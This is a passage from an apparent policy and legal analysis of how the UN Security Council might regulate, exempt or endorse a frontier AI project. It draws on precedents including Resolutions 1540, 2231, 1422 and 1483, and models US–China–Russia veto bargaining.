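Resolution 1540 had one close precedent, Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' funds. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2002 that the Council had started legislating. He thought this could usefully supplement slow treaty-making if the Council did it prudently. Stefan Talmon, writing in the same journal in 2005, also accepted that the Council could impose general duties, but only if they concerned peace and security, were proportionate to the threat, and had the support of the membership at large.

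Other lawyers denied that the Council had this power. Matthew Happold argued in 2003, about Resolution 1373, that the Council may use Chapter VII only in response to a specific situation. Daniel Joyner made a similar case against Resolution 1540 in a 2007 article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*. He argued that the Charter gave the Council emergency powers against particular threats and left general rules on weapons to treaties that states are free to accept or refuse.

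Ahlström answers that the limit to specific situations comes from the Council's earlier practice and does not appear in Article 39. Article 41 does not rule out the resolution either, because the measures it lists are only examples. He concludes that no Charter provision makes the resolution manifestly unlawful. He is more cautious about an argument based on Articles 11 and 26, which give the General Assembly and the Council only an advisory role in regulating armaments in general. According to this argument, the Council could disarm a particular state, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but could not set arms rules for all states.

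The sponsor of an AI resolution could avoid the argument about armaments by describing frontier AI as a civilian technology, but would then find it harder to show that the technology's spread threatens the peace. Stressing the military dangers would make the threat more convincing but would also revive the argument about armaments.

Supporters of Resolution 1540 also denied that it was legislation, since each state chooses its own measures. This argument is only partly convincing, because paragraph 2 requires parliaments to pass a law and sets out roughly what it must forbid. Some governments complained in the debate that this intruded on their legislatures. Datan thinks Resolution 1540 also had less political legitimacy than Resolution 1373, because its main duties were not based on a text that states had negotiated together. The drafters of Resolution 1373 had borrowed from a recent treaty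 on terrorist financing. Resolution 1540 did at least supplement a set of older treaties, and no such set exists for frontier AI.

### What governments did with their new duties

Ahlström treats compliance as a practical test of whether states accepted the resolution. By the deadline of 28 October 2004, only 59 of the 191 UN members had reported to the committee. By comparison, states had submitted 112 reports under Resolution 1373 by the end of 2001, three months after its adoption. By April 2006, 129 members had reported under Resolution 1540 and 62 had not.

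The committee's review that month also showed how uneven the laws were.

| Measure | States reporting it, April 2006 |
|---|---|
| Some export controls on weapons-related items | 80 |
| Penalties for breaking export laws | 69 |
| Controls on transfers of technology without physical goods | 38 |
| A ban on non-State actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 |
| Controls on financial services connected with such exports | 16 |

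The figure for transfers without physical goods would be worrying for AI, because a trained model is a computer file that a thief can send abroad without passing through customs. Many governments had simply cited existing laws for implementing the older treaties, and these laws often did not cover non-State actors.

Most of the governments that had not reported were in developing countries, and over half were in Africa. A shortage of officials was probably a bigger reason than protest. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes a Council debate in February 2007 at which South Africa, Peru and others said that small states found the reporting difficult. Indonesia, though, was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba objected to "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might allow actions against the Charter.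 All but a few UN members have since reported at least once.

The Council created the committee for two years but has kept renewing it, and Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended its mandate to 30 November 2032. The committee's powers have grown much less than its lifespan. The Council formally gave it a group of experts in 2011, but the Stimson Center notes that they may not approach a government uninvited. Council members still disagree about how independent the experts should be. The Council also asked the committee in 2011 to consider producing a technical guide for states, but none has appeared. Forty-seven states have submitted voluntary action plans. A survey of the officials whom governments had named as contacts reached 105 states and received 34 replies.

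A committee of this kind could help a small country write an export law for AI chips. It would do little to help a government find out what was happening inside an American datacentre, because it would depend on reports from the US government and visits that the US had agreed to.

### Punzi's proposal to extend the resolution

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening Resolution 1540 to account for AI. The paper is about how AI affects weapons of mass destruction and does not address whether the Council should approve an AI project. Punzi notes that an autonomous system built to deliver such a weapon already counts as a means of delivery, since the resolution's footnote covers "unmanned systems" specially designed for that purpose. AI might also make traditional weapons of mass destruction easier to produce. More controversially, she suggests that generative AI could become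 a weapon of mass destruction in its own right, by spreading deception that destabilises whole societies. She recommends that the Council cover these effects explicitly and add guidelines for implementing the new provisions.

Punzi also thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. This is right for means of delivery, which must be "specially designed" for the weapons, but doubtful for the "related materials" in paragraph 3. The footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design or make the weapons, if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers them. Datan describes how the drafters added equipment and technology in December 2003, and how much this widened the range of goods covered that have ordinary commercial uses.

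An AI model that could help design a pathogen might therefore come under the existing resolution once a government put it on a control list. The United States came close in January 2025, when its Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) to its list of controlled exports. Four months later, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It is unclear whether an American listing would create duties for anyone else because, as Ahlström notes, the Council did not specify whose national list counts. Either way, the only effect on a frontier project would be an obligation to guard its model.

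### Paragraphs 1 to 3 rewritten for AI

Suppose instead that the Council applied the whole approach to frontier AI, and kept the 2004 definition of a non-State actor. The main duties might read:

1. *Decides* that all States shall deny support of any kind to non-State actors that try to build, obtain, transfer or use a covered AI system;
2. *Decides* that each State shall pass and enforce effective laws forbidding non-State actors to do any of these things, or to attempt, assist or finance them;
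3. *Decides* that each State shall keep account of covered AI systems, AI chips and model weights on its territory, guard them against theft, and control their export.

The most immediate effect would be on private companies. American companies can now train frontier models without a federal licence, but a company that merely breaks no law is probably not acting "under the lawful authority" of the United States, since the phrase suggests that a government has authorized the work. The US government would have to stop such companies or license them, and it would surely license them, which would exempt them from the ban. Any other government, including China's, could do the same for its own developers.

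Every state-backed project could then continue, and none would have special standing. This would help peace somewhat, because a named government would be responsible for each project and terrorists would find it harder to obtain a dangerous model. But it would give the sponsor of the American project very little of what it wanted.

The Council would only have left the project outside a prohibition, without declaring it lawful. The dispute over "illicit acquisition" in 2004 shows how hard other states would work to stop anyone from treating that as approval. Governments without their own frontier AI would have the same reason to object that non-nuclear states had then.

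A resolution modelled on 1540 would also fail to protect the project from its most likely attackers. Paragraph 3 would require the United States to guard its own datacentres, but would not require China to refrain from attacking them. A hacker in the Chinese military would not be a non-State actor, because he or she acts under the authority of a state. Paragraph 1 would forbid China to help a criminal gang steal the model, because the gang would be obtaining a covered system. If the gang only corrupted the training run, it would not obtain a system, and China could help it without breaching the paragraph.

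Licensing might even make political acceptance harder, because a company with a federal licence looks more like an arm of the American government than an independent company does.

### Weak points in this reading

Resolution 1540 barely addresses governments' own chemical and biological weapons because two conventions already prohibit them, and paragraph 5 keeps those conventions in force. Its definition, which excludes state programmes, therefore left only a modest gap in 2004. Frontier AI has no such conventions, so the same definition would leave states almost entirely unrestricted.

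That openness might not last, because the Security Council can follow a general finding with measures against a particular government. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, it repeated its general finding on proliferation and declared that it would determine whether a state's breach of its non-proliferation obligations threatened the peace. By then it had taken measures against North Korea and Iran. The United States could veto any such step against its own project.

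Another difficulty is that Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of "any State". A company that failed to get a licence in America could move to a small country with cheap electricity and a friendly government, and once licensed there it would no longer be a non-State actor. That country would still owe the duties in paragraph 3, but the resolution contains no test of which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", and each government has largely judged for itself. An AI version would need minimum conditions for a licence, which the Council has never written for nuclear, chemical or biological work.

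It can also be hard to tell whether someone has a state's authority. Datan doubts that the 2004 definition would have settled the case of Khan, whose network was tied to the Pakistani state in ways that let the government deny responsibility. Governments could just as easily make it unclear whether an AI laboratory has their authority. If many countries instead set up a joint body with its own legal personality, its authority would come from a treaty and not obviously from "any State". The drafters would have to mention such bodies, or they might accidentally ban the kind of project that rivals are most likely to tolerate.

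### The missing definition and the missing treaties

Using Resolution 1540 as a model for AI assumes that the Security Council could define which AI systems a resolution covers. Resolution 1540 does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but its drafters could rely on decades of treaties and practice. Even so, Ahlström found that the definitions the resolution does include raised more questions than they answered.

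Drafters of an AI resolution could set a limit on the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. A fixed number is easy to write into law, but the Council would have to keep revising it as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. A definition based on what a system can do would need less revision, but inspectors could apply it with confidence only after the system existed, which is too late for a government that fears the training run itself.

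Control lists would be no easier to agree on. The supplier groups had lists of sensitive nuclear, chemical and biological goods long before Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004. The most important controls on AI chips are American and are meant to hold China back. China would be very unlikely to vote to make them binding on all states, and the United States would not want a neutral list that required it to sell.

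The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that these gaps would also affect how well states complied. In 2006 the committee found the most promising results for chemical weapons, at least where the resolution's demands matched those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ahlström gives much of the credit to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose staff had spent years helping governments write the necessary laws. Frontier AI has no equivalent treaty or organisation, so the Council's committee would also have to do this work, with experts who could not visit a government uninvited.

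Washington could try to turn the model into a form of approval by having the Council ban every attempt to build superintelligence, by states as well as private actors, except the US-led project. This would give that project a standing no other had. But all five permanent members could tolerate Resolution 1540 in 2004 because none of them had to give up a weapon, and this ban would lack that advantage.

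## Earlier resolutions that approved a particular undertaking

The Council has exempted particular nuclear work in Iran from its sanctions, shielded some peacekeepers from an international court, and recognised the American and British occupation of Iraq. The United States sought all of these resolutions, so they are a fair guide to what a powerful sponsor can get. However, the Council has never banned a technology for every state but one.

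### The nuclear agreement with Iran

From 2006 the Council adopted resolutions that imposed sanctions on Iran and required it to suspend sensitive nuclear work and cooperate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran insisted that its programme was peaceful. On 14 July 2015 it reached a settlement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with Germany, the European Union and the five permanent members. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said Iran would cut its centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent. It would then need a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

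Six days after the settlement, all fifteen members of the Council sponsored Resolution 2231 and voted for it. New Zealand's foreign minister, who presided, said that it gave the agreement international legal force. This was true of only part of the text, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces. The main paragraphs on sanctions begin with "Decides, acting under Article 41", but in paragraph 1 the Council only "endorses" the agreement and urges the parties to carry it out.

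Paragraph 2 is the closest the resolution comes to the ban on interference in the hypothetical American draft. In it the Council "calls upon" all states to support the agreement, including by "refraining from actions that undermine implementation of commitments" under it. Bombing a centrifuge hall that Iran was dismantling as promised would plainly go against this paragraph, but it is less clear that it would breach a legal duty. The Council invokes Article 25 in the preamble, which supports reading the paragraph as binding. But other paragraphs begin with "Decides" rather than "calls upon", which weakens the case for that reading.

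The exemptions were firmer. In paragraph 21 the Council lifted its earlier bans on supplies and technical help for three jobs:

- converting two cascades, or linked sets of centrifuges, at the Fordow site to produce stable isotopes;
- exporting Iran's enriched uranium above 300 kilograms in exchange for natural uranium;
- modernising the Arak reactor to an agreed design.

A state that helped with these jobs had to notify the Council's sanctions committee ten days in advance and be able to check where the goods ended up. The exemptions would still apply if the old sanctions returned. They were legal permission in the full sense, because the Council itself had made the help unlawful.

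In paragraph 27, the Council decided that the provisions of the nuclear agreement applied only between Iran and the other parties, and should not set precedents for any other state or for international law. The clause covers the contents of the agreement, such as how much uranium Iran could keep. It does not mention the Council's method of endorsing a plan in one paragraph and creating duties in others, so the sponsor of an AI project could still copy that method. A similar clause might even help an AI resolution pass, since China could vote for an American project without conceding that the next one deserved the same treatment.

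Another feature worth copying is that the Council's resolutions on Iran cited Article 41 and expressed concern about proliferation without formally determining that a threat to the peace existed. Drafters of an AI resolution who could not agree on what threatened the peace might try the same approach, but this would give later opponents an argument that the binding paragraphs lacked a proper basis.

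The arrangement also included an unusual way to end it, known as snapback. Any state that was party to the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it did not adopt one within thirty days of the complaint, the sanctions returned. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could restore the sanctions alone by complaining and then vetoing the resolution.

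Snapback would address China's worry that an American veto could keep a ban on sabotage in force indefinitely. If the ban lapsed thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue it, China could end it by complaining that inspectors had lost access to the datacentre and then vetoing the continuation. But the ban would protect the United States only as long as China wanted it to, since China could also end it with a false complaint.

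### The attacks of June 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. In June, while it was still in force, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow and Arak, which were both named in the exemptions. This is weaker evidence against the value of Council approval than it first appears, because the nuclear agreement had broken down long before.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and announced the return of American sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes what followed. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the agreed limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra inspections it had accepted in 2015. It argued that the remaining parties had not done enough to preserve the benefits it was due. By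 early 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapon-usable material within days. They also thought Iran was at least a year from fitting that material into a warhead and had not decided to build one.

Iran's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on the 2015 agreement. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had breached them by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

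Israel justified its attack as a last opportunity to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It also cited Iranian missile strikes in 2024 and said the two countries were already in an armed conflict. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of Israel, so its case depended on Israel's. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports that some lawyers accepted the argument from an existing conflict. Mary Ellen O'Connell replied that armed conflict means organised fighting, and that there was none when Israel struck. An essay in Just Security, an American online journal, called the Israeli attack plainly unlawful because no Iranian armed attack was under way or imminent. Marko Milanovic, cited in another Just Security essay, thought the operation almost certainly illegal.

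The critics have the stronger argument, at least if Article 51 requires an attack that is occurring or about to occur. Governments were more divided than lawyers. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned the Israeli operation, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. When the Council met on 22 June to discuss the American bombing, only Israel clearly supported it, and China, Russia, Pakistan and others doubted or denied that it was lawful. The Council had condemned the attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981, but it did not condemn these attacks, and this time one of the attackers, the United States, had a veto.

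The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites do not show what would happen to a project that kept to its terms and was protected by a binding ban on interference. The Council had endorsed only an agreement that kept Iran's enrichment low, and by 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The Council also had not clearly ordered anyone to leave the sites alone.

The earlier years of the agreement come closer to such a test. Between January 2016, when the sanctions relief began, and the American withdrawal in May 2018, no publicly known attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility, although Israel sent agents to Tehran in January 2018 to steal Iran's nuclear archive. Explosions then damaged the Natanz site in July 2020 and April 2021, and most observers blamed Israel. The resolution was in force throughout, but the bargain behind it had changed. This suggests that the bargain restrained attackers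 more than the resolution did, although two years without a known damaging attack are weak evidence.

The case should still worry a sponsor for two reasons. Israel was not a party to the agreement and had always opposed it, so it had no benefits under the agreement to lose. The United States had submitted Resolution 2231, but it bombed the sites a decade later under a different president. A Chinese vote for an AI resolution would be no better a guide to China's actions ten years later.

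The attacks also reduced what outsiders knew about the programme. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By July 2026, a senior UN official was telling the Council that the agency had lost track of activity across all of Iran's declared facilities (The National, *UN says IAEA lost oversight of Iran's nuclear programme after US-Israeli strikes*, 2026). An attack on a datacentre could have a similar effect if the sponsors responded by expelling inspectors and moving copies of the model elsewhere.

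The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Council for keeping inspectors out. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council will probably do little because China and Russia opposed the report. UN sanctions on Iran had returned through snapback in September 2025, but China and Russia deny that the complaint that triggered it was valid.

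Even so, neither Washington nor Tehran has given up on Council approval. After further strikes in 2026, they signed a memorandum in June that was meant to lead to a final settlement. Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* transcribes a senior American official's reading of it to reporters. In the last paragraph, the two governments agree that "a binding UNSC resolution" will endorse the final deal. In the first, they promise each other not to attack, rather than leaving that commitment to the Council. By July the United States was accusing Iran of breaking the memorandum by firing on ships and neighbouring countries, and by September the talks had stalled.

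### Shielding peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court

An exemption that favoured the United States had a different outcome. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, began work on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. The US government feared politically motivated prosecutions of its soldiers. According to the *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422 . 1487* (2016) by the Coalition for the ICC, a group that campaigned for the court, the United States announced that it would oppose the renewal of every UN peacekeeping mandate unless the Council acted. On 30 June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia.

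The Council gave way on 12 July and unanimously adopted Resolution 1422 under Chapter VII, as the United Nations' *Press Release SC/7450* (2002) records. It asked the court, for twelve months, not to start or continue any case against personnel from states that had not joined the court over their acts in an operation the UN had set up or authorized. It also decided that states must do nothing inconsistent with this request, and said it intended to renew the request every July for as long as necessary.

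The Council did not have to override the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, to do this, because Article 16 lets it suspend an investigation or prosecution for a year by a resolution under Chapter VII. Critics replied that the article was meant for pausing a particular case, for instance during peace talks, and did not allow immunity for a whole class of people before any case existed. They added that the Council had identified no threat to the peace. It had found only that making it easier for states to contribute to peacekeeping served international peace and security. Crimes of War (2002), an online magazine on the laws of war, reported that Canada and Mexico openly criticised the compromise.

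Support had weakened by the time the exemption came up for renewal. Resolution 1487 passed on 12 June 2003 with twelve votes, while France, Germany and Syria abstained. Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that renewing the request every year could undermine both the court and the Council, according to the United Nations (2003). Pakistan voted yes, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, denied that the Council could unilaterally amend treaties that states had freely joined, as UN News' *UN peacekeepers exempted from war crimes prosecution for another year* reports. He made the same argument about Resolution 1540 a year later.

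In the spring of 2004, published photographs showed American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The pictures made it embarrassing to vote for an exemption for American personnel, even though the court could not have tried the guards because neither Iraq nor the United States had joined it. Annan spoke out against another renewal and China expressed reservations. On 23 June the United States withdrew its draft because it could not count on nine votes. No veto was needed, and the exemption expired a week later.

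The Council can therefore exempt a powerful state's personnel from a rule that other states have accepted, at least where the rule leaves room for an exemption. Keeping the exemption was harder. The American veto helped the United States obtain the first resolution because it could end missions that other members wanted, but it could not help in 2004, when Washington had too few votes to renew the exemption.

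The United States did better with narrower requests. In August 2003 the Council authorized a force for Liberia in Resolution 1497 and gave states outside the International Criminal Court (ICC) exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel there, unless they waived it. In 2005 it put a similar clause into Resolution 1593, which referred the war in Darfur to the ICC. Neither clause had an expiry date, so the United States needed no further votes to keep it. Other members had an immediate reason to accept each clause, because they wanted the force or the referral.

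It is hard to say whether Resolutions 1422 and 1487 protected anyone. The ICC brought no case against a peacekeeper in the two years they covered, but it might well have brought none without the resolutions.

If states ever agreed to ban the training of superintelligence, Washington could ask the Council for a similar exemption. A one-year exemption would be much easier to obtain than an open-ended one, but five of the ten elected members would change before the vote to renew it. A serious accident at an American laboratory, even one unconnected with the project, could then turn members against renewal, as Abu Ghraib did. An exemption that lasted until the end of a single training run would carry less of this risk.

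### Iraq after the invasion

A project's backers may prefer to start work first and ask the Council to deal with the result later. The United States and the United Kingdom did roughly this in Iraq. They invaded in March 2003 after failing to win a new resolution authorizing force. They claimed that Resolution 678, which in 1990 had authorized the use of force to free Kuwait, still authorized them to act when read with later resolutions. France, Russia, China and many other governments disagreed.

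By May the two governments controlled Iraq but lacked some of the legal powers they needed to run it. UN sanctions still restricted Iraqi oil sales, and the law of occupation requires an occupying army to leave a country's laws in place as far as it can. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised in March that remaking Iraq's government would need the Council's authority.

The Council supplied much of this authority on 22 May in Resolution 1483. Fourteen members voted in favour. Syria missed the vote but said afterwards that it would have voted yes with more time. In the preamble, the Council recognised the authorities, responsibilities and obligations of the two states as occupying powers. It lifted most of the sanctions, directed oil revenue into a Development Fund for Iraq, and let the occupiers decide how to spend the money in consultation with an interim Iraqi administration.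 It also protected Iraqi oil until the end of 2007 from people with claims against the country.

The resolution did not make the invasion lawful. It contains no words to that effect, and the term "occupying powers" does not imply approval. The law of occupation applies to any army in control of foreign territory, however it got there. France's president, Jacques Chirac, had said in March that he would not accept a resolution that legitimised the war. His government could vote for this one without changing its position. In September 2004, sixteen months after the Council had recognised the occupation, Annan said that the invasion had been illegal under the Charter.

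The Council can approve an intervention after the fact when its members want to. In 1992 it commended a group of West African states for their efforts to restore peace in Liberia, where they had sent troops two years earlier without seeking the Council's approval. The Council deliberately left any similar praise out of Resolution 1483 on Iraq.

Besides regulating the occupation, the resolution gave the occupiers permission to do things that the law of occupation alone would probably not have allowed, and the revenue to do them. It also helped some governments take part. In July 2003 Japan passed a law that relied on the resolution to send troops for reconstruction. But India declined to send a division that month, and said it could consider doing so under an explicit UN mandate. The occupation had gained some political acceptance, but opponents of the war could work with its outcome and still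 consider the war wrong.

The resolution was less successful at making the occupiers accountable. A board with members from the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and an Arab development fund was to oversee audits of the Development Fund. The board first met in December 2003, after the occupiers had been spending the money for months. An American inspector general later found that they had not kept adequate control over about $8.8 billion of it.

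For an AI project, approval after the fact would come too late to prevent the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect during development. Once the system was finished, other governments would vote on its use: who could inspect it, who shared the benefits, and what the United States must not do with it. China could support strict rules while stating that it had never accepted the training run. The United States might settle for that, as it did in 2003.

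In Iraq, however, the Council could refer to the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations, which already set out what an occupying power owes the people under its control. No comparable law covers the owner of a superintelligent system, so the Council would have to write the owner's duties to everyone else itself, while one of its permanent members held both the system and a veto.

Such approval might also encourage states to start before negotiating. If Beijing expected the Council to accommodate whoever finished, it would have a stronger reason either to stop the American run or to finish its own.

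### The American project compared with these cases

| | Iran, 2015 | Peacekeepers, 2002–2004 | Iraq, 2003 | Hypothetical AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The United States, after a deal with Iran and the other permanent members | The United States, threatening to block peacekeeping | The United States and the United Kingdom, already in control | The United States, with no deal with China |
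| What stood in the way | The Council's own sanctions | The jurisdiction of a court the United States had not joined | Sanctions and the law of occupation | No ban on training |
| Who could check compliance | IAEA inspectors | National authorities, mainly | Auditors under a board that started late | Nobody, unless the draft provides for it |
| How the approval could end | A complaint, then a failed vote to continue relief | Expiry after a year without nine votes | Recognition of an Iraqi government | Not stated in the draft |

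The request in the American draft is weaker than the one the Council granted on Iran in 2015, when the states that could have vetoed the resolution had already negotiated the agreement. The Council can endorse a plan that some permanent members merely tolerate, as it did with the American plan for Gaza in Resolution 2803 of 2025, but an AI project would have to rely on the states it had left out not to veto the resolution.

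The Council also has less to offer an American AI company than it had to offer Iran or the occupiers of Iraq. It could lift sanctions on Iran and release oil money to the occupiers, but the company already has chips and electricity. An exemption from a ban on training would be valuable to the company only if states first imposed the ban, and Washington would be unwise to support a ban just to obtain an exemption. The Council might have more to offer a joint project, because it could ease export controls that kept chips from some of the partners.

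Verification would be harder than in Iran, where inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. At a datacentre, they could count chips and measure electricity, but they could not determine from those figures what a model had learned or whether its owners had copied it. The Council adopted Resolution 2231 in July 2015, but the UN sanctions ended only in January 2016, after the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. Washington could write its draft the same way, so that the ban on interference took effect only after inspectors had confirmed that the shared means of shutting the project down worked. It would then have to delay the training run until they reported.

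## What the American and Chinese vetoes rule out

The United States can write inspections, delays and expiry dates into its draft, but any of the five permanent members can veto it. The terms each member will accept depend on what it expects to happen if the Council adopts nothing.

### When a permanent member lets a draft pass

A permanent member lets a draft through if it prefers having the resolution to having none. It may also let through a text it mildly dislikes, because casting a veto has drawbacks. Let R be the value the member puts on having the resolution, N the value it puts on having none, and V the value it loses by casting a veto. The member vetoes only if R is less than N − V. A draft passes if none of the five permanent members meets this condition and at least nine of the fifteen Council members vote yes.

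Casting a veto usually does a permanent member some harm, but not much. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) notes that the vetoing state does not have to explain itself at that meeting, though every one has chosen to speak. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, points out that when China uses its veto, it also weakens the only security body in which it is the equal of the United States. These drawbacks have not made vetoes rarer. Permanent members cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years.

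N is the value of having no resolution, not of having no American project. If China vetoes the draft, the United States will probably train its model anyway, since no law forbids it. China is therefore choosing between an American project with Council approval and one without it. Approval would make the project more acceptable to other governments, and the ban on interference would take away China's option of sabotage. China would lose on both counts and gain nothing, so it would veto.

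To avoid a Chinese veto, the draft resolution has to give China something it could not get by blocking the text. The United States must also value China's consent more than what it concedes in return.

The Charter's drafters intended the great powers to be able to block one another. At San Francisco in 1945, the sponsoring governments said that permanent members could not be expected to take on duties under a decision they had not agreed to. Gladwyn Jebb, a British official who worked on the Charter, thought the League of Nations had failed because the great powers disagreed about essentials. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, he believed that no international machinery would work until they agreed.

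### Bargaining when one state can act alone

In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten uses a game-theoretic model of bargaining among states with conflicting interests. Each state holds a veto, but the superpower can also act without the Council, alone or with an ally. He finds that this option helps the superpower win agreements that others would otherwise veto, though these agreements usually fall short of what it wanted most.

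A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A scale from 0 to 10 measures how freely the United States can build and use a superintelligent system. The United States wants 10, China wants 2, and the present position is 4. Each government's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wants.

Suppose first that the United States could not act without the Council's approval. The United States would veto any draft below 4 and China any draft above 4, so nothing would change.

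Now suppose the United States can go ahead alone and reach 10, but would lose the equivalent of 2 points in lost allies and extra defences. It will accept any draft at 8 or above, because it would lose no more than 2 under the draft. China will accept anything up to 10, because it expects to end up at 10 if it blocks the draft. Any draft between 8 and 10 can therefore pass. China dislikes all of these outcomes but cannot get a better one with its veto.

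This works only if China believes the Americans would act alone. If it thinks they are bluffing, it will veto a draft at 9, and the Americans will then act alone. The United States will lose 2 instead of 1, and China 8 instead of 7. Voeten likewise finds that uncertainty about the superpower's resolve can lead to unilateral action that every state would rather have avoided.

AI differs from this picture because China can also act outside the Council. Suppose that Chinese sabotage would lower the expected outcome of a unilateral American project to 7, and that the risk of retaliation would add 1 to China's loss. China's loss without a resolution is now 6, so it will reject any draft above 8. The American loss has risen to 5, so the United States will accept any draft at 5 or above. The best draft it can now get is 8, which was previously the lowest it would accept.

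If sabotage brought the expected outcome down to 5, the United States would lose 7 by going ahead and only 6 by staying at 4. It would stop, and China would have no reason to approve anything. Hendrycks and colleagues predict this deterrence.

The numbers also depend on China keeping its side of the bargain. If China could let the resolution pass and then secretly corrupt the training run, the United States would be foolish to concede much for its consent. China therefore needs to verify what the project is doing, and the United States needs to verify who is behind any failure. Because cyberattacks are hard to trace to a government, the United States should be willing to concede less.

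### The likely votes on three drafts

The vote on the American draft is the easiest to predict, assuming that the United States will proceed with or without approval, that China and Russia fear the finished system, and that the text offers them only assurances. Britain and France would probably vote yes as allies. China would veto the draft, and Russia probably would too. Removing the binding ban on interference would reduce what China gave up, but China would still gain nothing from the words of welcome, which would have some value to the United States.

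The United States might offer China concessions substantial enough to change its vote, such as permanent Chinese inspectors, a joint off-switch and a guaranteed supply of advanced chips. It would then have to decide whether the project was still worth leading on those terms, and it could withdraw the draft resolution if not. It would also have to deal with Russia separately, because concessions to China might not benefit Russia.

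Now suppose the United States and China have agreed to build one system together and ask the Council to endorse it. Both would vote yes, so Russia would be the main obstacle. If the joint system could find every nuclear submarine, Russia's deterrent would be vulnerable to two governments instead of one. But a veto would defy China, on which Russia depends heavily for trade, and Russia could expect the project to continue anyway. Russia would most likely bargain for a share of the benefits or a guarantee about its nuclear forces, then abstain. It would probably veto if it came to believe that doing so would delay the project or that the system threatened its survival.

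The joint draft also needs seven more votes. Britain and France could supply two, though each might resent being excluded. The other five would have to come from elected members, which would want to know what they would get. A promise of access to the technology might be enough for many of them.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that Washington and Beijing have agreed at all. Once they had, a resolution would add little to the trust between them, though it would be more useful for reassuring everyone else.

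A draft resolution recognising an American project and a separate Chinese one would require less cooperation. Both countries would accept the same limits, perhaps on the size of training runs and on automated AI research, and neither would interfere with the other's work. Whether either country would veto the draft depends on how it judges its chances in an unrestricted race.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to either country, losing is worth 0, and recognised parity is worth 6 to each. A government that puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent values the race at 5 and accepts parity, but one that puts its chance at 80 per cent values the race at 8 and vetoes. Each will accept only if it puts its chance at 60 per cent or less. Mutual overconfidence would therefore defeat the draft even if the countries were evenly matched.

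Fear of disaster makes agreement easier. If both governments see a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in war or loss of control, and value either outcome at 0, the expected value of racing falls by a fifth. Each would then accept parity even if it thought it had a 75 per cent chance of winning an otherwise safe race. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner could therefore do more to get the draft adopted than careful negotiation over its wording.

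Russia would have less reason to veto mutual recognition than a joint project, since the United States and China would be racing anyway and the limits would restrain both. It might insist that any state could have a project recognised on the same terms. That would also answer the complaint, which India and others have long made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the rules create two classes of states. The United States and China could agree to this condition without giving up much while few other countries had the chips to compete.

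| Draft | United States | China | Russia | Likely result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a US-led project | Yes | Veto | Veto | Fails | Terms that China and Russia value more than freedom to oppose the project |
| Approval of a joint project | Yes | Yes | Abstains after concessions | Passes if elected members share the benefits | Russia comes to see the system as a threat to its survival |
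| Recognition of both projects under shared limits | Yes, if unsure of winning | Yes, if unsure of winning | Abstains or votes yes | Passes while both expect a close and dangerous race | Either country becomes confident of a safe victory |

These predictions assume that each government has one settled view. A new president, or an intelligence report that the other side was months ahead, could reverse a vote even if the draft resolution stayed the same.

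### What a failed vote leaves in place

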